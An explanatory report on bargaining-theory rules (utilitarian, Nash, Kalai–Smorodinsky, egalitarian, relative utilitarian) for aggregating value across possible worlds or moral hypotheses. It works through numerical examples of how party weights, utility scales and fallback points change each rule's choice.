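# Choosing a bargaining solution to aggregate value across possible worlds

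## Possible worlds as bargaining parties, and what the four rules choose

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how parties with different interests can settle on one joint plan. A bargaining solution is a rule that chooses a plan based on what each available plan is worth to each party and what each party gets if there is no agreement. Economists developed these rules for negotiations between people, firms and states, but the same mathematics applies to a single agent who does not know which of several possible worlds it is in, or which of several hypotheses about its own values is correct. Each world or hypothesis counts as one party, and the agent's plan of action is the agreement.

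The usual way to act under uncertainty is to weight each world's outcome by its probability and add up the results. This can put everything into one world and leave nothing for another, which some people find unacceptable, especially when the probabilities are unreliable or when rival hypotheses measure value in units nobody knows how to compare. Bargaining theory offers several alternatives, whose properties economists have studied since 1950. The four best-known rules are the utilitarian, Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky (KS) and egalitarian rules. They can give four different answers in a problem with two worlds and three plans.

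### Turning an uncertain choice into a bargaining problem

Suppose an agent thinks worlds A and B equally likely. It has to settle on a policy, meaning a plan fixed in advance that says what to do in every situation that may arise. There are three on the menu:

| Policy | Utility in A | Utility in B |
|---|---|---|
| Specialise for A | 12 | 0 |
| Hedge | 6 | 4 |
| Specialise for B | 0 | 5 |

If the agent adopts none of the policies, it gets 0 in either world. A farmer who must buy seed before knowing whether the season will be wet or dry faces roughly this kind of choice. The policies give (12, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 5), with the value in A listed first.

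The numbers are utilities in the technical sense, a notion that Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, took from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In Nash's example, someone who knows that a coin toss will decide between a Buick and a Cadillac holds a half-and-half mixture of the two prospects. If a person's preferences over such mixtures are consistent enough, there is a function u that ranks them, and the utility of a mixture is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its parts. Replacing u with au + b, where a is positive, leaves the ranking unchanged, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which days are warmer. So the zero and the unit of each party's scale are conventions. If A and B are two states of the weather and the agent has one utility function for both, then 12 in A and 5 in B are already in the same unit. If A and B are rival hypotheses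 about what is worth wanting, we haven't yet established that the two numbers share a unit.

The agent can also choose a lottery over policies. If it tosses a fair coin between specialising for A and hedging, it expects 9 in A and 2 in B, halfway between (12, 0) and (6, 4). Other odds give the other points on the line between them. The feasible set contains every utility combination that some policy or lottery over policies can give, which here is the four-sided region with corners (0, 0), (12, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 5). The region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that convexity assumes the parties can agree on a lottery and that each of them values a lottery at its expected utility. His example is a couple who cannot decide between the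 park and the movies and let a coin toss or Sunday's weather settle it. Where randomising is impossible or forbidden, the feasible set is just the separate points, and the rules need different definitions.

A point in the feasible set is Pareto optimal if no other feasible point is better for one party without being worse for another. In the example, these points form the frontier, a bent line from (0, 5) through (6, 4) to (12, 0). Along the first stretch, gaining 6 units of utility in A means losing 1 unit in B. Along the second, gaining another 6 units in A means losing 4 in B. The rules disagree mostly because they handle this change in the trade-off differently.

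The fallback point, also called the disagreement point or BATNA ("best alternative to negotiated agreement"), is what each party gets without an agreement, here (0, 0). The ideal point lists the highest utility each party could get if the policy were chosen for it alone, here (12, 5), and no policy reaches it. Kıbrıs computes these maximums only over agreements that leave nobody below the fallback, while other authors compute them over the whole feasible set. The two versions differ when one party's favourite policy would push another below its fallback, which cannot happen in this example.

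In a negotiation, any party can bring about the fallback by refusing to sign, but a possible world cannot refuse anything. The rules discussed here can still be applied to possible worlds because they depend only on the feasible set and the fallback, so two problems with the same numbers get the same solution however different they are physically. Kıbrıs notes that economists have criticised this feature. Nash meant his solution as a prediction of what rational bargainers would do. An agent considering several hypotheses does no haggling to predict, so in that case the rule has to be judged as advice.

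Expected utility maximisation is the benchmark for all of them. For each policy, the agent multiplies the utility in each world by the probability of that world and adds the results, then chooses the policy with the highest total. With even odds, specialising for A scores 6, hedging 5 and specialising for B 2.5, so the agent specialises for A. If it turns out to be in B, it gets nothing, though a defender of the method would say the bet was still a good one.

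Agents also differ in when they choose. An updateful agent revises its probabilities as evidence comes in and picks the action that is best given its current probabilities. An updateless agent picks the policy that is best from its starting viewpoint and keeps to it after the evidence arrives. *Updateless Decision Theory* presents the second approach as a response to dynamic inconsistency, meaning desires that conflict over time. Its example is a person who is indifferent between $100 in one week and $200 in two weeks, but much prefers $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, so that waiting alone changes their preference. In bargaining, an updateless agent keeps counting worlds that the evidence has since ruled out, so the question of how much weight each world deserves stays relevant for as long as the agent follows its policy.

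The essay *Geometric UDT* treats an agent's several hypotheses about what is valuable as parties that bargain over its policy. The fallback is whatever an updateful agent would have done, and the Nash rule picks the agreement. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies bargaining theory to a related case, in which the parties are separate agents in parts of the universe that cannot affect one another. On this view, they can still gain from cooperating because each agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere choose.

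In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either person's goals. Alice's utility equals the total spent on her. Bob's has diminishing returns, with x units spent on him by one person yielding √(2x). The fallback is that both spend only on themselves, which gives Alice 10 and Bob about 3.16. Under the Nash rule, Alice spends about 8.15 of her units on herself and the rest on Bob, while Bob spends about 3.15 of his on her. Alice's utility rises to about 11.3 and Bob's to about 3.85. Bob gains because the first units Alice spends on him add more to his utility than the last units he would have spent on himself.

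### The formulas, and how to compute them

Party i has probability pᵢ, fallback dᵢ and ideal mᵢ, and a policy or lottery gives it utility uᵢ. Its gain is uᵢ − dᵢ. Its share is that gain divided by the largest possible gain, (uᵢ − dᵢ)/(mᵢ − dᵢ), which runs from 0 at the fallback to 1 at the ideal.

#### Utilitarian

The utilitarian rule picks the policy with the largest sum of utilities, Σ uᵢ, or the largest weighted sum, Σ pᵢuᵢ, which is expected utility. Lotteries need no separate check, because a lottery's total is an average of the totals of the policies it mixes and so cannot exceed the largest of them. The three policies total 12, 10 and 5, so the rule picks (12, 0).

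The formula does not include the fallback, so the rule can choose a policy that leaves some party worse off than no agreement would, unless it is restricted to policies that leave every party at least as well off as the fallback. The rule can also produce ties, and breaking them requires a further principle.

#### Egalitarian

The egalitarian rule gives every party the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible. Formally, it maximises the smallest uᵢ − dᵢ. The rule goes back to Kalai (1977), *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. On a graph, it chooses the point where a line from the fallback, along which all gains rise equally, meets the frontier.

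With two parties, the quick way is to find the two neighbouring policies on the frontier where one gives A the larger gain and the other gives B the larger gain. Here these are hedging, which gives A 6 and B 4, and specialising for B, which gives A 0 and B 5, so the answer is a mixture of the two. If q is the probability of hedging, the gains are equal when 6q = 4q + 5(1 − q), so q = 5/7. The agent therefore specialises for B with probability 2/7, and each world gains 30/7, or about 4.29.

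Insisting on equality can waste value. If the only policies were (3, 3) and (9, 3), the equal point would be (3, 3), even though (9, 3) gives A 6 more and B no less. This happens only where the frontier has a flat or vertical stretch.

#### Kalai–Smorodinsky

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives every party the same share of its possible gain, (uᵢ − dᵢ)/(mᵢ − dᵢ), and makes that share as large as possible. This is equivalent to maximising the smallest share. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposed the rule for two parties. On a graph, the rule chooses the point where the straight line from the fallback to the ideal point crosses the frontier.

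To compute it, we convert each utility into a share of that world's ideal and proceed as for the egalitarian rule. Specialising for A gives shares of 100% and 0%, hedging gives 50% and 80%, and specialising for B gives 0% and 100%. World A has the larger share under the first policy and world B has it under the second, so the lottery mixes these two. If q is the probability of specialising for A, the shares are equal when q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.8(1 − q), which gives q = 3/13. The lottery therefore specialises for A with probability 3/13 and hedges with probability 10/13. It yields utilities of about (7.38, 3.08), which is 61.5% of the ideal in each world.

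The egalitarian and KS rules therefore move away from the hedge in opposite directions. The egalitarian rule moves toward B because hedging gives B the smaller raw gain, while the KS rule moves toward A because hedging gives A a smaller fraction of the most it could have gained.

#### Nash

The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the gains, Π (uᵢ − dᵢ), over the policies and lotteries that leave no party below its fallback. A reader of *Geometric UDT* pointed out that two losses multiply to a positive number, so without this restriction the rule could choose a policy that is terrible for both parties. The weighted form raises each gain to the power of that world's probability, (uᵢ − dᵢ)^pᵢ. When the probabilities are equal, the weighting doesn't change the choice.

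The product is 0 for either kind of specialising and 24 for hedging. Mixing in a probability q of specialising for A changes the product to (6 + 6q)(4 − 4q) = 24(1 − q²), which falls as q rises from zero. Mixing in a probability r of specialising for B gives 6(1 − r)(4 + r), which also falls as r rises. So the rule picks the hedge, (6, 4), with no randomising.

Nash's main example ends at a corner as well. Bill and Jack have nine small goods between them and no money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. By Nash's table of values, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5.

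#### Relative utilitarian

Relative utilitarianism maximises the sum of the shares, Σ (uᵢ − dᵢ)/(mᵢ − dᵢ). This is the utilitarian rule applied after rescaling each party's utilities to run from 0 to 1. The name comes from *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999), which deals with preferences over lotteries in social choice. Work in that field usually sets the zero at each person's worst outcome. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2023) sets it at the fallback instead, as this report does. In the running example the fallback is also the worst outcome, so the two versions agree.

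The sums are 1 + 0 = 1 for specialising for A, 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 for hedging and 0 + 1 = 1 for specialising for B. The rule picks the hedge, as Nash does, but it maximises a sum rather than a product.

The next table scores all five outcomes by all five standards. Each rule picks the outcome with the largest number in its column.

| Outcome (A, B) | Sum (utilitarian) | Smallest gain (egalitarian) | Smallest share (KS) | Product of gains (Nash) | Sum of shares (relative utilitarian) |
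|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 0) | 12 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| (7.38, 3.08) | 10.46 | 3.08 | 61.5% | 22.7 | 1.23 |
| (6, 4) | 10 | 4 | 50% | 24 | 1.30 |
| (4.29, 4.29) | 8.57 | 4.29 | 35.7% | 18.4 | 1.21 |
| (0, 5) | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |

### How the rules are related

The formulas come from two choices. The first is whether to work with raw gains or with shares, and the second is whether to maximise the smallest of them, their product or their sum. With raw gains, maximising the smallest gives the egalitarian rule, maximising the product gives Nash, and maximising the sum gives the utilitarian rule. With shares, the same three options give KS, Nash and relative utilitarianism, respectively.

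Nash is on both lists because dividing each gain by a constant also divides the product by a constant, so the same option still has the largest product. In *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, Nakamura (2025) uses this to write the Nash rule as maximizing the product of shares and the KS rule as maximizing the minimum share.

The Nash point can also be seen as a compromise between maximising the sum and splitting the gains equally. Rachmilevitch credits Lloyd Shapley with showing in 1969 that, among rules that don't depend on the choice of units, only Nash's makes a choice that is both utilitarian and egalitarian for some scaling of the utilities. In the example, dividing all utilities in A by 6 and all those in B by 4 turns the hedge into (1, 1), so its gains are equal. Specialising for A becomes (2, 0) and specialising for B becomes (0,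 1.25), so the hedge also has the highest sum, tied with specialising for A. It follows that, on the original scale, the Nash point lies on the frontier between the utilitarian and egalitarian points, as (6, 4) does between (12, 0) and (4.29, 4.29).

The differences between the rules can also be read as differences in belief, which may be the more useful reading for an uncertain agent. Treutlein points out that every Pareto-optimal point maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. When the parties are possible worlds, these weights look just like probabilities, so one can ask what an ordinary expected utility maximiser would have to believe to accept each rule's choice.

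In the example, specialising for A is best for anyone who gives A a probability above 40%. Hedging is best between 1/7 (about 14%) and 40%, and specialising for B is best below 1/7. The KS lottery is acceptable only at exactly 40%, where specialising for A and hedging tie, and the egalitarian lottery only at exactly 1/7. The agent's real probability for A is 50%, so every rule except the utilitarian one has the agent act as though A were less likely than it believes. *Geometric UDT* openly accepts this for the Nash rule, and describes it as replacing the agent's "honest" prior with a "fair" one. That replacement will seem reasonable to someone who doubts the honest probabilities or thinks each hypothesis is owed something regardless, but plainly mistaken to someone who thinks those probabilities already contain everything relevant to the decision.

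### When the rules agree

Sometimes the choice of rule makes no difference. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union negotiating a tariff t between 0 and 1 with a country that wants to join it. The Union prefers a low tariff and the country a high one, and both get 0 if the talks fail. He varies the two utility functions and solves each case by the Nash, KS and egalitarian rules. The two utilitarian columns below follow from the same functions.

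| Utilities (Union; candidate) | Nash | KS | Egalitarian | Utilitarian | Relative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − t; t | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | all tie | all tie |
| √(1 − t); √t | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 1 − t; √t | (0.67, 0.58) | (0.62, 0.62) | (0.62, 0.62) | (0.75, 0.50) | (0.75, 0.50) |
| 2(1 − t); t | (1.00, 0.50) | (1.00, 0.50) | (0.67, 0.67) | (2.00, 0.00) | all tie |

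All four rules agree in the second row, where the problem is symmetric (swapping the two parties leaves the feasible set and the fallback unchanged) and the frontier curves outwards everywhere. Symmetry makes the parties' ideals equal, so the KS and egalitarian rules both choose the equal point. The other two rules maximise the sum and the product, and no unequal point maximises either one. The midpoint between an unequal frontier point and its mirror image has the same sum as that point and a larger product. Because the frontier is curved, the midpoint lies strictly inside it, so both parties can do better still.

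When the frontier is a straight line, as in the first row, this argument still works for the product but fails for the sum, because every tariff gives the same total. The utilitarian rule therefore ranks all tariffs equally.

In the third row, both parties could get at most 1, so each party's share equals its gain. KS therefore gives the same result as the egalitarian rule, and relative utilitarianism the same result as the utilitarian rule, whatever the shape of the frontier.

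In the fourth row the frontier is straight but lopsided, because the Union's utilities are twice what they were in the first row. For two parties, Nash and KS always coincide on a straight frontier between the parties' best outcomes when each party's best outcome leaves the other at its fallback. On such a frontier, the parties' shares of their ideal gains add up to 1. Two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so Nash gives each party half of its ideal gain. KS does the same because it requires equal shares. Doubling the Union's utilities moves the egalitarian and utilitarian choices in opposite directions.

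The forum post *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives an example with a straight frontier in which Nash and KS agree on a split that side payments could improve. Alice and Bob split 100 tokens, which Alice can cash in for a cent each and Bob for ten million dollars each. Under both rules, each gets 50 tokens, worth 50 cents to Alice and $500 million to Bob. If they can also pay each other, this split is badly inefficient, because Bob should take all the tokens and pay Alice out of the proceeds. If they have enough money to pay for any move along the frontier, the frontier is also straight in dollars, and both rules maximize the total and divide it equally. Possible worlds seldom have such a currency, since an agent can't spend in world B what it earns in world A.

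Without the hedge, the running example has only two options, (12, 0) and (0, 5), and the lotteries between them form a straight line. Nash and KS both choose a fair coin toss, which gives (6, 2.5). The egalitarian lottery gives each world 60/17, or about 3.53. Relative utilitarianism ranks all points on the line equally. The utilitarian rule still specialises for A.

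## Setting up the problem: parties, fallback, scales and weights

Before any of the rules can run, someone has to list the parties, give each one a weight, choose a unit for its utility and say what happens without an agreement. The running example simply stipulated all of this. A real agent has to decide it, and a bad decision does different damage under different rules. Every rule needs the list of parties. The other needs vary:

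| Rule | Probability weights | Common unit across parties | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | needed | needed | not used |
| Egalitarian | not used | needed | needed |
| KS | not used | not needed | needed |
| Nash | needed | not needed | needed |
| Relative utilitarian | needed | not needed | needed |

Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, gives a similar list and thinks an agent has a better chance of settling the probabilities and the zero points than the units. That favours the Nash solution, which doesn't need a common unit.

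### Who counts as a party

Suppose the agent realises that world A comes in two versions, which differ only in the colour of a pebble on a distant moon. Every policy is worth the same in both. If each version counts as a party, the unweighted Nash rule includes A's gain twice in the product and maximises x²y, where x is the utility in A and y the utility in B. The best point moves from (6, 4) to (8, 2.67), which the agent reaches by hedging with probability 2/3 and specialising for A with probability 1/3. With n versions, A's utility is 12n/(n + 1), so nine versions give (10.8, 0.8). The agent doesn't care about the pebble, so splitting A by its colour shouldn't change the chosen policy.

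Using probabilities as exponents removes the effect. Each version of A gets half of A's 50%, and x^0.25 · x^0.25 = x^0.5, so the agent hedges again. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the weighted Nash rule to an agent uncertain between moral theories and call this property clone independence. They count it as an advantage over simply following the most credible theory, because splitting that theory into two variants can leave a different theory as the most credible. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, showed that the weighted Nash solutions are exactly the ones the unweighted rule produces when parties are replicated. So the weighted rule picks (8, 2.67) when A has probability 2/3.

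Unweighted sums have the same problem. Two copies of B raise the hedge's total to 14, above the 12 from specialising for A. Copies don't affect the egalitarian and KS rules, because these rules depend only on the worst-off party, and a copy is never worse off than its original.

The Laplace rule, the classic advice for an agent without probabilities, lacks that immunity. It gives every state the same probability. If one option yields 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, and another yields 1 and 7, their averages are 5 and 4. Splitting the second state into two duplicates changes the averages to 4 and 5, which reverses the ranking. Critics have treated this as fatal to the Laplace rule, but Gustafsson (2022) proves in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* that any rule that avoids such reversals must give up another principle that looks just as hard to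 reject.

The proof is short. By symmetry, (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally good. If splitting the second state makes no difference, (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) are equally good too. By symmetry again, (1, 2, 2) is as good as (2, 2, 1). It follows that (2, 1, 1) is as good as (2, 2, 1), although (2, 2, 1) is better in one state and worse in none. (The argument also assumes that rankings are transitive and that adding an option to the menu doesn't change how two others compare.)

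Maximising the minimum leads to this conclusion. The same indifference means the egalitarian rule can choose (3, 3) when (9, 3) is available. The natural fix is leximin, which breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off party, but this makes the ranking sensitive to splitting a state again. Leximin ranks (2, 1) and (1, 2) equally, yet after the split it prefers (1, 2, 2) to (2, 1, 1). An agent that can use lotteries avoids this particular problem, because it would toss a coin and get an expected 1.5 in every state before and after the split.

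Gustafsson also considers counting two states as distinct only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. This probably doesn't help much, because somebody could always offer a bet on the colour of the pebble.

Probability weights deal with identical copies, but they don't settle how to group situations that differ. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe an agent with two moral theories and two possible states of nature, where all four combinations are equally likely:

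| Option | Theory 1, state 1 | Theory 1, state 2 | Theory 2, state 1 | Theory 2, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the theories are the parties, option a gives each an expected 1.5, for a product of 2.25, while b gives them 2 and 1, for a product of 2, so the Nash rule picks a. If the states are the parties, both options give 1.5 in each state and the rule is indifferent. It is also indifferent if each of the four theory-state combinations is a party, since both products are 4. The results differ because the rule averages within a party and multiplies between parties. An agent should therefore treat two parties as separate when it is unwilling to let a gain for one make up for a loss for the other. The agent has to judge when that is the case, because no formula determines it.

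### How much each party weighs

With the parties fixed at A and B, the probability of A changes the answers as follows:

| Probability of A | Expected utility | Weighted Nash | Egalitarian | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0, 5) | (3, 4.5) | (4.29, 4.29) | (7.38, 3.08) |
| 30% | (6, 4) | (6, 4) | (4.29, 4.29) | (7.38, 3.08) |
| 50% | (12, 0) | (6, 4) | (4.29, 4.29) | (7.38, 3.08) |
| 75% | (12, 0) | (9, 2) | (4.29, 4.29) | (7.38, 3.08) |
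| 99% | (12, 0) | (11.88, 0.08) | (4.29, 4.29) | (7.38, 3.08) |

Weighted Nash hedges whenever A's probability is between 20% and 50%. Above 50%, it gives A a percentage of its ideal 12 equal to A's probability. The egalitarian and KS rules ignore the probabilities in the first column. This is clearly a fault if the 99% comes from a century of weather records, because the egalitarian lottery has an expected utility of 4.29 and the KS lottery 7.34, compared with 11.88 for specialising for A. But if the agent made up the 99% just to fill in a formula, ignoring it is the reason to use these rules.

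Anyone who chooses the egalitarian rule or KS to avoid probabilities still has to decide which hypotheses are too unlikely to include as parties. Suppose we add a far-fetched third hypothesis, C, which values only a fourth policy that is worth 1 to C and nothing to A or B. The egalitarian rule adopts C's policy with probability 30/37, or 81%, and leaves every party with 0.81. KS adopts it with probability 8/21, or 38%. Weighted Nash adopts it with exactly the probability assigned to C, even if that is one in a million.

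Both rules also have weighted forms. The weighted egalitarian rule makes the parties' gains proportional to their weights. *On the Non-Symmetric Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* covers weighted versions of KS. The simplest way to build one is to make the shares proportional to the weights. With A's weight at 99%, the weighted egalitarian rule gives (11.82, 0.12) and this version of KS gives (11.92, 0.05), both close to weighted Nash.

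Although these weights make the Nash solution insensitive to duplicates, they make the egalitarian and KS rules sensitive to them. If A and B start at even odds and A is split into two versions with 25% each, the weighted egalitarian rule requires each version of A to gain half as much as B, which changes the answer from (4.29, 4.29) to (2.31, 4.62). The weighted KS answer changes from (7.38, 3.08) to (5, 4.17).

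*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) uses the probabilities to set the fallback instead. In its model, each moral theory owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in it, and without a deal that share is spent in the way the theory ranks best. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and 40% in one that favours local soup kitchens. No trade would be better according to both theories, so 60% of the money goes to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens. If a dollar to each theory's favoured charity is worth five times as much, according to that theory, as a dollar to the other charity, and the two scales are comparable, maximising expected value would send all the money to deworming.

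In another of their cases, both theories gain from trade. Jane is evenly split between a theory that wants more births and one that wants fewer. Spending all her money on one theory's favourite charity is worth 10 to that theory and −10 to the other, while spending it all on malaria nets is worth 3 to both. If each theory spends its half on its own charity, the effects cancel and both get 0. Starting from that fallback, the unweighted Nash rule puts all the money into nets, so both get 3. The credences already determine each theory's share of the money in the fallback, so adding probability exponents would count them twice.

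### Whether the parties share a unit

Halving the unit of B's utility doubles B's numbers, so the policies become (12, 0), (6, 8) and (0, 10). The totals are now 12, 14 and 10, so the utilitarian rule switches from specialising for A to hedging. The egalitarian solution also changes, from (4.29, 4.29) to a point worth (6.86, 3.43) in the old units. Nash, KS and relative utilitarianism select the same outcomes as before, since all three can be computed from shares.

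Scaling up B's utilities makes the utilitarian rule favour B more and the egalitarian rule favour A more. Garrabrant illustrates this with two utility monsters, parties whose utility scales lead a rule to give them nearly everything. Cookie Monster gets an enormous amount of utility from every cookie, so a utilitarian gives him almost all the resources. Oscar the Grouch hates everything, and even the best world is worth only a tiny fraction of a unit to him, so an egalitarian trying to raise the minimum devotes almost everything to him. Similarly, multiplying world B's utilities by 100 makes the utilitarian rule specialise for B, while dividing them by 100 makes the egalitarian rule give B about 4.99 of its possible 5, in the old units, and A only 0.05.

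Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a more realistic version of the Cookie Monster example. Heiyau is almost sure that insects can't suffer, but about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time, so even a very small credence that they can suffer is enough to make her spend nearly all her time and money on them.

Whether an agent should want scale invariance depends on what the parties are, even though it seems to protect against both monsters. Two states of the weather already share a unit, so doubling B's numbers would mean that twice as much is at stake in B. Yet Nash and KS would make the same choice if hedging and specialising for B were worth 400 and 500 in B instead of 4 and 5. An agent that knows its stakes has no reason to discard that information, so scale invariance is a disadvantage here. The agent would need another reason to prefer Nash, such as distrust of the probabilities.

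Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, sees a split of this kind at the core of bargaining theory. Under the Nash and KS solutions, utilities are numbers that can't be compared across parties, while under the egalitarian and utilitarian rules they measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay.

A gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but rival hypotheses about value may have no common unit. Kaczmarek and colleagues ask what unit could connect absolutist deontology, which sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, with scalar utilitarianism, which only ranks outcomes as better or worse. William MacAskill and others defend a universal scale for all moral theories. If they are right, an agent should use that scale. Otherwise, the utilitarian and egalitarian rules have no definite answer until someone arbitrarily picks a unit,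 and that choice can determine which option the rules select.

A rule without a common unit can't register that a decision matters more to one theory than to another. It can still register that a theory cares more about one issue than about a second issue. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example is Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reducing extinction risk or to helping homeless people. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory that cares mostly about where the money goes and a commonsense theory that cares mostly about the killing:

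| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

In each pair, the utilitarian theory's value comes first. If Jenny makes the two choices together under Nash, with a fallback of (−10, −10), she lets two die and funds the reduction of extinction risk, so each theory gets its preferred option on the issue that matters to it. If she makes them separately, she tosses a fair coin for each, and the expected result is (0, 0). The same happens under KS. Expected value maximisation gives the same answer whether she makes the choices together or separately, as long as the theories treat the issues as separable. An agent using Nash should therefore bundle its decisions, but nobody can bundle a lifetime of them, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious objection to Nash.

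### A scale on which utilitarians and egalitarians agree

If nobody knows the right units, one option is to look for units that make the utilitarian and egalitarian rules agree. Shapley made that agreement a condition for accepting an outcome in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967, published 1969). Garrabrant argues for Shapley's result again with probability weights, and the outcome that then meets the condition is the weighted Nash point.

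To see why, rescale each party's utility so that its gain at the weighted Nash point is 1. This doesn't move the Nash point, which maximises the average logarithm of the gains, Σ pᵢ log gᵢ, where gᵢ is party i's gain. Suppose another policy had a higher average gain, 1 + ε. Mixing in a small probability t of that policy would raise the average gain by εt. Near g = 1, log g grows at the same rate as g, so the average logarithm would also rise by about εt. But the Nash point already has the highest average logarithm, so no such policy exists and the Nash point is utilitarian. It is also egalitarian, because a policy that gave every party more than 1 would have an average gain above 1.

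In the running example, this means dividing A's utilities by 6 and B's by 4, as before. A small step from the hedge towards specialising for A raises A's gain by as much as it lowers B's, so the average doesn't change. A small step towards specialising for B lowers A's gain by four times as much as it raises B's.

The converse also holds. Suppose a point gives every party a gain of 1 and no policy has a higher average. The average logarithm of any policy is at most the logarithm of its average, which is at most log 1 = 0, and the point already achieves 0. So it must be the Nash point. Garrabrant added this step after Caspar Oesterheld asked in the comments whether the solution was unique. The argument requires all parties to have equal gains. If egalitarianism only means maximizing the smallest gain, three parties can have many solutions, because when one party's utility is scaled down enough,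 its gain is the smallest whatever the other two get.

The result doesn't measure how much A's utility is worth compared with B's, because the scale is derived from the bargaining solution. In the example, one unit in B counts for 1.5 units in A. Without the hedge, the Nash point is (6, 2.5) and one unit in B counts for 2.4 units in A, even though the value of outcomes in each world hasn't changed.

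Rachmilevitch (2014), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, argues that the Nash solution lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian points on the original scale but leans towards the utilitarian one. If Nash and the egalitarian rule choose the same point, the utilitarian rule chooses it too, provided that only one point has the highest sum of utilities. But Nash and the utilitarian rule can agree on a point that the egalitarian rule doesn't choose. For example, when the frontier has corners at (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0.7), they both choose (1, 0.7), while the egalitarian rule chooses (0.75, 0.75). When both parties' ideals equal 1 and the frontier is smooth, Nash lies between the utilitarian point and the point that maximises the average of the sum of the two utilities and the smaller of the two.

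A later paper by Rachmilevitch defines the midpoint differently and finds that Nash can lean toward either the utilitarian or the egalitarian side. If two parties divide a pie and have utilities x^α and x^β, with different exponents between 0 and 1, Nash is on the utilitarian side when α + β is below 1 and the egalitarian side when it is above 1. For two parties, *Egalitarian–utilitarian bounds in Nash's bargaining problem* (2016) also places Nash between relative utilitarianism and KS.

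None of this carries over safely to three or more worlds. Suppose three parties can turn the whole of a divisible resource into 12, 6 and 1 units of utility respectively. The utilitarian rule gives them utilities of (12, 0, 0), and the egalitarian rule gives each 0.8. Nash gives each party a third of the resource, for utilities of (4, 2, 0.33). The second party gets more under Nash than under either other rule, so an agent can't assume that Nash will always give each world a utility between those the other two rules give it.

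### What happens without an agreement

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that for moral theories there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. The agent has to choose a fallback because it leads to sensible decisions. In the running example, at even odds, the choice matters a great deal:

| Fallback | Nash | KS | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resources, or each party's worst outcome: (0, 0) | (6, 4) | (7.38, 3.08) | (4.29, 4.29) |
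| A coin toss between the parties' favourite policies: (6, 2.5) | (7.13, 3.25) | (7.13, 3.25) | (6.90, 3.40) |
| A status quo that favours B: (2, 4) | (4, 4.33) | (4, 4.33) | (2.57, 4.57) |
| A threat on B's behalf to make A lose 24: (−24, 0) | (3, 4.5) | (5.45, 4.09) | (0, 5) |

The KS column uses Kıbrıs's definition of the ideal point, which excludes agreements that put anyone below the fallback. If the ideal point stayed at (12, 5), the KS solution with the coin-toss fallback would be (7.38, 3.08). The utilitarian rule chooses (12, 0) in every row. If the agent excludes policies that leave a party below its fallback, the utilitarian choice becomes (8.25, 2.5) in the coin-toss row and (6, 4) in the status-quo row.

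Having no resources is a natural fallback when the agent is dividing a budget and the parties care only about what it buys. Garrabrant wants the zero point to be an achievable default world, so that every party can do at least that well simultaneously. The status quo is easy to identify, but it favours whichever hypotheses the agent already acts on. *Geometric UDT* instead uses what an updateful agent would have done as the fallback.

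An option that nobody wants can change the bargain when each party's fallback is its worst outcome, even though that fallback looks neutral. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who is choosing between grant applications and is split evenly between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. With the all-animals value first, cash transfers are worth (10, 10), vegan leaflets (20, 0) and disease eradication (15, 9). The worst values are (10, 0), and the Nash solution selects disease eradication. Then someone applies for a grant to inject rats with random chemicals, worth (−50, 0). The worst values become (−50, 0), and the Nash solution switches to cash transfers. The all-animals theory loses 5 units because of an experiment that it ranks last and that nobody was going to fund. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst outcomes only from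 Pareto-optimal options, which excludes the rat experiment.

A lopsided fallback can outweigh the probabilities. With A at 99% and B at 1%, a fallback of (−3000, 0) makes weighted Nash specialise for B, because A has so much to lose from disagreement.

Threats work the same way. In the last row of the table, B gains from a loss that A never suffers, which rewards parties for finding ways to hurt each other. This objection is serious when the parties are separate agents. An agent's own hypotheses can't develop ways to hurt each other, so the agent has no reason to give them a threat-based fallback.

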